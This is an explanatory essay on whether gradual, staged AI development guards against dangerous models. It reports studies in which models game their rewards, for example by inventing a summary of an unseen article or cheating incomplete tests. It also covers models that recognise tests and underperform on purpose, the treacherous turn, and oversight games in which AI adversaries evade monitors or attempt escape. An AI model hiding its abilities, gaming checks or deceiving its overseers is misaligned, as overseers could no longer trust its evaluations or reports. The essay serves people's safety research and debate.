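Much of the evidence for letting a model move to its next stage is that it behaved well in the last one. The proof that small steps prevent a dangerous model depends on this evidence being reliable, because it assumes that tests show what a model can do. A model could break that assumption by hiding its abilities or aims. Even a model that hides nothing could change once it becomes more capable or is trained further.

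### Why a weak AI might cooperate

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI whose aims conflict with ours cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own aims once nobody can stop it. In his story, years of experience teach people that smarter AI systems are more reliable, and the latest system proves reliable in careful tests in a closed environment. People then release it, and this time the smarter system is not more reliable.

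*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, gives two reasons why an AI that cooperates while it is weak might stop once it is powerful. A weak AI gets more of what it wants by trading with people than by fighting them, and it has to seem friendly because its operators can still shut it down or change its goals. Once the AI can take what it wants and resist shutdown, neither reason applies, so it can stop cooperating without any change in its aims.

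A clean record is stronger evidence of good aims if an AI with bad aims would be likely to slip up. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its AI has bad aims, and the AI then passes ten stages without trouble. Assume that an AI with good aims would pass every stage. If an AI with bad aims had a 20% chance of slipping up at each stage, the developer's estimate should fall to about 1%. If that chance were only 1% per stage, the estimate should still be about 9%, and if an AI with bad aims would never slip up, it should stay at 10%.

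The chance of a slip probably falls as the AI becomes more skilled, so good behaviour at later stages is weaker evidence. If that chance is 20% in each of the first three stages and zero after that, the suspicion falls to about 5%, and a hundred more good stages wouldn't lower it further.

The argument applies only to an AI that wants something beyond its current task, understands that people will react to the behaviour they see, and can wait for a better opportunity. None of this is evidence that any particular AI has bad aims.

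### Whether clumsy deception comes first

Bieger and colleagues replied that a baby AI cannot conceal anything. If so, its early behaviour accurately reflects its aims, but only those it had at the time. Wang expected an AI to keep gaining new goals from experience, and its early behaviour would give no information about those.

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit argues that a continuous rise in ability should produce clumsy deceivers before skilful ones. He therefore suggests that developers use deception tasks as tripwires, watching the scores throughout training and slowing down or pausing when they begin to climb. A system that deceives badly would also let researchers try out remedies and might convince people who doubt the danger. Developers would then have more than one chance to get alignment right.

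For this to work, the motive to deceive has to appear while the skill is still poor. An AI that has learned to bluff in games or write convincing villains might already be good at deception when it first has something to hide. Developers also have to find out why an AI failed a test, not just train the AI to stop the behaviour. A commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum question about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expects that training an AI not to scheme would only make its scheming harder to see. Another replied that scheming is only an assumption.

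*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that capable language models can recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour during it, even underperforming on purpose. Such models are past the stage at which Bieger and colleagues thought concealment was impossible. Researchers caught these models, which fits Kulveit's expectation, but they would not have recorded any cases in which a model hid its behaviour successfully.

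### Whether aims change as ability grows

An AI could also pass every early test honestly and become dangerous later. Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that AI development may include a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to extend far beyond what it trained on but the good behaviour its developers taught it does not. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced brains that can also do physics. But people don't use those brains to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception.

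The argument relies on a difference between beliefs and aims. False beliefs make plans fail in any field, so a system that learns from failure gets better at many things at once. An aim that differs from the one the developers intended doesn't make plans fail, so no similar process corrects it.

Several reviewers quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* think people could correct AI systems' aims as they go along. The philosopher Will MacAskill considers sudden large leaps in intelligence unlikely. He expects people to align an AI somewhat below human level, then use its help to align the next one, and so on. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, questions whether the crucial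 problems would be invisible in weaker models if abilities grew gradually and people looked harder.

Good behaviour at one stage may not predict the next because weaker models lack the opportunity to do catastrophic harm. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* points out that developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to kill everyone during a test, so the first such chance comes when people use the model. If yesterday's model never had that chance, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what today's model will do, even if it was only very slightly weaker, so making the steps smaller doesn't help.

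Another commenter compares alignment to the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which got too cold before launch and let hot gas escape. Seals either hold or fail, so successful launches in warmer weather were poor evidence about a launch in the cold. But the comparison also supports Christiano, because engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights and managers launched despite that warning.

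In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied on a very small scale how goals carry over between training stages. They trained simple agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Of the 108 agents in the main comparison, 96 trained in two stages, each with its own goal object. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

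After the second stage, agents still favoured features of the first goal, even when those features were not part of the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change its final preferences considerably. A developer who watched only the second stage would see the agent find the right object but would not learn what else it preferred.

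However, the preferences were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and in about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. A simple mathematical model also predicted preferences from the agents' training history. These results are encouraging for predicting the next stage, but the mazes didn't get harder between stages, so the experiment doesn't show how growing ability affects aims.

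### How minor cheating can lead to worse

Flawed rewards can also make behaviour worse from stage to stage. Specification gaming means getting a high score in an unintended way. In a test from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), models had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one task was empty. The automatic check tested only the answer's format, and one model invented a summary of an article it had never seen.

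A model that learns minor cheating at one stage might go on to something worse at the next. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that began with milder forms of gaming, such as flattery. Some of what the models learned carried over to worse behaviour that they had not practised, so an easy-to-hard order can apparently teach misconduct as well as skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which rewarding certain kinds of gaming also led to worse behaviour.

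Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight test settings, the later model in every pair gamed the task more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The comparison has only two points per pair, so it doesn't show whether gaming rose steadily during training or jumped.

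Beigi and colleagues trained models to write programs and tracked them through successive checkpoints. They rewarded the models for passing an incomplete set of tests, and used a complete set to measure whether the programs really worked. In a model with 14 billion weights, the pass rate on the complete set peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Cheating rose to about 65% over the last 60 steps.

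At each checkpoint, the researchers also asked the model about finished programs. The model first became better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the incomplete tests, and then at explaining how an incorrect program could pass them. It improved at all three before cheating became frequent, and a combined score for its answers predicted later cheating better than the current cheating rate did.

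This is a promising early warning because it works while behaviour still looks good. But the score measures whether a model understands what a test misses, which is also useful for an honest programmer to know. When the team switched to rewarding complete tests, cheating almost stopped but the score stayed high. Cheating quickly returned when they restored the flawed reward. A developer who looked only at behaviour during the honest stage would have thought the problem was solved.

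### Letting each model supervise the next

MacAskill's hope that each AI will help align its successor is an old idea in alignment research called bootstrapping. If supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens, several small gaps should be easier to handle than one large one. Two groups have tested this.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model to label examples and trained a larger one on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

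share recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered half of the 30-point gap.

In chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the performance gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the supervisor was not much weaker than the student. The team therefore added two models of intermediate size, each trained on labels from the previous model and then used to label examples for the next. This recovered noticeably more of the gap, especially for the largest students.

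In preliminary experiments on language tasks, intermediate models helped only slightly. They didn't help at all in training a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where direct supervision usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Dividing the gap probably gained little because, in these two settings, a wider gap didn't reduce the share recovered. On the language tasks, encouraging the strong model during training to trust its own confident answers raised the share recovered across the widest gap from about 25% to nearly 80%, without intermediate models.

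These experiments used old models, and the students had no reason to deceive their supervisors. Burns and colleagues add that the models had already read a lot of human writing about such tasks, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated the stronger model as an opponent. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an adversary, and used the results to rate each model's skill in each role on the Elo scale from chess. On this scale, a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

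Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if an overseer that beat a slightly stronger model could trust it and use it as the next overseer. Every step has to succeed. If a gain in general ability improves both roles equally, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is

*P* = [1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*D*/*n* − *A*)/400</sup>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

where *D* is the total gap in general ability and *A* is the overseer's advantage over an adversary of equal general ability. For a gap of 1,000 points, this gives:

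| Number of steps | Overseer 600 points ahead at equal ability | Evenly matched at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.32% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.21% |
| 6 | 62% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 44% | under 0.001% |

Small steps help a great deal when the game favours the overseer, but only up to a point, because even against an opponent of nearly equal ability, the overseer in the middle column loses about 3% of the time, and that risk adds up over many steps. When the players are evenly matched or the game favours the adversary, one large step is best, but it is very unlikely to succeed.

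With the number of steps chosen to suit each game, the estimated success rates across a gap of 400 points were low:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a role-played AI from escaping | 9.4% |

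The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a range of gaps, but one is best for larger gaps because extra ability helps the attacker more than the overseer.

These percentages are not estimates of how often real oversight would fail, because the adversaries were ordinary models told to play a role and the calculation treats the steps as independent. If a model deceives its overseer and then becomes the next overseer, later failures could be closely linked. The more robust finding is that the best number of steps depends on whether the overseer has an advantage, which developers would have to measure.

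### Staging the safety training

Developers can also divide safety training into stages. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this with three models of 8 to 9 billion weights, using versions with the built-in safeguards already removed. Each request in the training data came with a safe answer and an unsafe one, and training made the safe answer more likely relative to a fixed reference copy of the model.

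The team had the untrained model answer each request and counted a pair as easy if the model's answer was closer to the pair's safe answer than to the other one. They sorted the pairs by this measure and divided them into three stages. Each stage started with its easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones, and the model from one stage became the reference copy for the next.

They then tested the models on three collections of harmful requests that differed from the training data. Averaging their results over the three collections and three models gives:

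| Training | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 85% |
| One stage, random order | 23.5% |
| One stage, fixed easy-to-hard order | 19.3% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% |
| One stage, harder pairs added gradually | 13.9% |
| Three stages, harder pairs added gradually | 9.9% |

Adding harder pairs gradually evidently helped more than dividing training into stages, but the two worked best together. The full method also reduced the average success rate of five kinds of attack on the safeguards from 37.4% to 20.9%. In this case staging produced a desirable kind of jump, as the models' preference for safe answers over unsafe ones rose suddenly at the start of each new stage.

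The result is good evidence about how to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, at least for models of this size. But Kumar and colleagues staged only the safety training, and scores on two general tests changed by about 3 points at most, so the result isn't evidence that acquiring capabilities gradually is safer. A refusal also doesn't show what a model's aims are, or whether it will still refuse after more training.

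Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a language model to follow a set of written rules, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for breaking one of them. The earlier training slowed the change in behaviour in one of the two experiments but didn't prevent it in either, although the model kept some of what it had learned. A developer therefore can't assume that a good result from the safety stage still holds after further training, and has to test the model again after every later stage that could reward different behaviour.

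## Sudden gains that come from outside the training schedule

A developer could retest a model after every stage of training and still be surprised, because some large gains need no further training. A gradual schedule also doesn't prevent people from speeding the whole schedule up by using AI to do the research, or from abandoning it because a competitor is catching up.

### One model, two scores

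In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles and published two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and carries out its moves. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record when it gets long.

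The foundation ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort with the standard harness added 45 points, while changing the harness at low effort added 80. Every run with OpenAI's features also cost less than every run without them, so expense wouldn't have stopped anyone from switching.

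OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining.

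The jump here was largely in the scores, since both models had the ability all along and the standard harness hid it. That doesn't help a developer who relied on the lower score. ARC Prize reasonably keeps the standard harness so that it can compare different companies' models on equal terms, but a test for dangerous capabilities has to measure what a model can do for someone who gives it the best available help.

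The model still matters a lot. With similar settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, although OpenAI ran that test itself and used a different set of puzzles. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes the two harnesses. The rise on the same harness, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large.

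Outsiders can write such software too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have raised Claude Opus 5's score on the same benchmark from 30.16% to 99.95%. No one has independently confirmed the figure. If it is right, a model can score modestly in its developer's tests and later gain most of the benchmark's points through someone else's software.

### What such gains are worth in compute

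*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to compare these gains with the steps in a training schedule. It measures each gain by how much more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one. If the original model was trained with compute *C* and an unimproved model would need *C′*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*.

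For example, Toolformer was a small language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than twentyfold. Some of the other techniques cost even less to add:

| Technique | Gain in equivalent training compute | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost of each use |
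|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20-fold | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Browsing the web to answer questions | over 13-fold | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | over 9-fold | none | 10 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | over 26-fold | 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in compute would. A fivefold increase is about 2.3 doublings, so a developer who tests at every doubling could see gains equivalent to two full stages between tests. In the earlier illustration, where each doubling adds 12 points and the largest safe step is 15, a fivefold increase would add about 28 points at once.

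This comparison overstates the breadth of the gains, because a calculator improves arithmetic while more training compute improves nearly everything. A narrow gain can still be dangerous if it supplies the one ability a model lacked. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The techniques are now old, and developers have since built several into training, as the K2 team did with tool use.

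Staging can address part of this problem. Developers can test each model with the strongest tools and software they can find, including programs written by outsiders, and repeat the tests when much better software appears. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer for software that doesn't exist yet. In the illustration, danger began at 80, the alarm was at 60 and the test error was 5. If later software could add 28 points, no training step would be small enough. Lowering the alarm to 40 would allow steps of up to 80 − 40 − 5 − 28 = 7 points.

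The right size for the buffer depends on inventions nobody has made yet, so companies have to guess. If the guess is too low, a company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access, but one that has published the weights can't take them back.

### Equal steps that come closer together

AI that speeds up AI research causes a different problem, because steps in capability can stay the same size but take less and less time. Suppose a developer takes ten equal steps. The first takes a year, and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, because better models help with the research.

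| Step | Months taken | Month completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 29.3 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 35.4 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 40.3 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 44.3 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 47.4 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 49.9 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 53.6 |

The first five steps take more than three years and the last five take 13 months. A three-month safety review fits easily into the early steps, but from the eighth step on, it takes longer than the step itself. If the pattern continued forever, the infinitely many remaining steps would all fit into the next six and a half months. No real process could do that, so the pattern must break eventually, but it might not break before the models become dangerous.

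### The evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic has begun publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

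The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, put the company closer to a sustained doubling. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the main figure, which is that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

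METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. If that is right, each doubling of compute now brings nearly twice the gain it used to. A rule that limits steps by raw compute would allow much larger steps in ability than its designers intended. In the illustration, a doubling that once brought 12 points would bring about 23, well over the safe limit of 15.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that number very uncertain. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Staff guessed in Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

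Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry, but outsiders then have to take METR's word for the conclusion. McCandlish also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and he reports METR's view that the pace could accelerate further.

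Outsiders who watch only released models may miss such an acceleration. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that including the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The article also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. METR (2026) had warned in May that Anthropic's risk report overlooked this kind of speed-up, which can become substantial long before AI does all the research.

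### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

If the pace doubles once, the interval between steps halves only once. The intervals keep shrinking, as in the ten-step example, only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which this happens.

Let *A* be the efficiency of the training algorithms, *Ȧ* the rate at which researchers improve it, and *C* the capability of the models. An elasticity *ε*<sub>*Y*,*X*</sub> is the percentage change in *Y* when *X* rises by 1%. With staff and compute held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

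*ε*<sub>*Ȧ*,*A*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*Ȧ*,*C*</sub> × *ε*<sub>*C*,*A*</sub> > 1

The first term reflects how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. The product represents the feedback from AI, in which better algorithms make better models, which help to find new algorithms. The total has to exceed 1 because the growth rate is *Ȧ*/*A*. If *A* rises by 1% and *Ȧ* rises by less, growth slows.

Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up improvements by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress gradually fades unless the company adds people or chips. If models become more useful in research and the 0.8 rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

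Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current gain at 9% per point, though it has been rising. The index grows by 15 points a year, so a 9% gain per point compounds to about 3.6-fold a year, and a 15% gain to about eightfold. The gap between 9% and 15% isn't very reassuring, because the estimate depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports can be badly wrong.

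This is consistent with METR's finding, because progress can double in speed without being able to sustain its own acceleration. The condition concerns a company whose resources stay fixed, whereas Anthropic's computing power kept growing during the year METR examined.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", which end on their own. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI improves only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1. Even making it free cuts the total only to 1, so AI can at most halve the cost until it improves the other process too. But a temporary spurt is still dangerous if AI reaches the danger level during it.

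Human work can slow the feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing most of the code. The delay also gives the company a commercial reason to hand the review to AI, even though staged learning relies on people having time to check.

Staging would cover this if it also required a minimum time between steps. In the ten-step example, requiring every step to last at least six months would have no effect until the fifth step, but would then delay the end from month 54 to month 71. Developers would need to define steps by measured capability, because compute no longer tracks capability well.

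Someone also has to measure capability inside the company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that there is not enough evidence to forecast automated research, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that include whether oversight keeps up. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as its automation index.

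### Starting early so as to go slowly

Some people have argued that slowing AI progress now would make it more sudden later. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this argument as its two writers think OpenAI understood it, though neither fully accepts it.

They claim that slow, continuous progress is safest, because safeguards can keep up and each model can help to align the next. They then argue that such progress is more likely if it begins early, because only a few companies can build leading models now, most of them take the danger seriously, and little unused computing power is available for anyone to exploit suddenly. Finally, they argue that safety researchers learn more from a month of working on very capable systems than from a month of waiting for them, so it can be worth giving up time now to have more later.

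Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a developer could use almost 11 times as much compute after a two-year ban on large training runs as before it. In the illustration, this build-up of unused computing power, or "compute overhang", would produce a step of 41 points, nearly three times the safe limit.

However, a developer would not have to use the whole overhang at once. It could resume with one doubling, test the result and go on from there. An overhang causes a jump only if somebody uses it in a single run, and the most likely reason to do that is fear of a rival. Governments could also slow the supply of chips. One commenter thought chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software because they depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

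The post concedes that a late start would be safer if progress were equally slow afterwards. Another commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. If that is right, hurrying uses up the time before takeoff and may gain nothing.

Even if a pause can trade time at a higher level of AI for time at the current level, its value depends on how much time is gained and lost, and on how much more useful the later time is. Two readers have offered estimates, neither based on data. One guessed that a pause gains six months at the current level and loses three at a higher level, so it would be worthwhile unless a later month is more than twice as useful as a month now. The other estimated that a later month is ten times as useful for alignment research, in which case the pause would not be worthwhile.

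Later months are valuable only if people use them for safety. In a sample week in July 2026, according to Mint, Anthropic used about 6% of the computing power in its AI research and development for safety work. That share could rise, but a company that speeds up now to have more time for safety later should be able to say how much of its later effort will go to safety.

### Whether a year or two would be enough

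The forum reader who asked about a 24-hour rise from preschool level to superintelligence expected the rise to take a year or two. He thought people would probably waste even that much time, because the safety problems would have no easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause. He said the situation would be different if the rise took thirty years.

Jan Kulveit replied that developers could still stop near human level. They might already be watching closely after a small disaster, or AI might become alarmingly good at manipulating people before it was generally capable. Profits from narrower AI services could also reduce the pressure to build something more powerful.

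The events of 2026 give each of them some support. People noticed the danger in time to discuss it, as Kulveit had hoped, but competition kept most of the pauses short. Agents broke into other companies' systems, and OpenAI paused training more than once. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. But Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and that President Trump rejected new rules. Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while preparing to go public.

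Staging can guard against sudden gains from competition only if the competitors adopt it too. The forum post quotes a proposal by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that developers collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". This would limit how far capability can jump in a given period of time, which a limit on the size of training steps can't do.

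Such an agreement would also have to cover chips. If it let training compute double each year while the chip supply grew 3.3-fold, then after three years developers would have about 4.5 times as much unused capacity, relative to their training runs, as at the start. The longer it lasted, the more a developer could suddenly increase its training compute when the agreement broke down.
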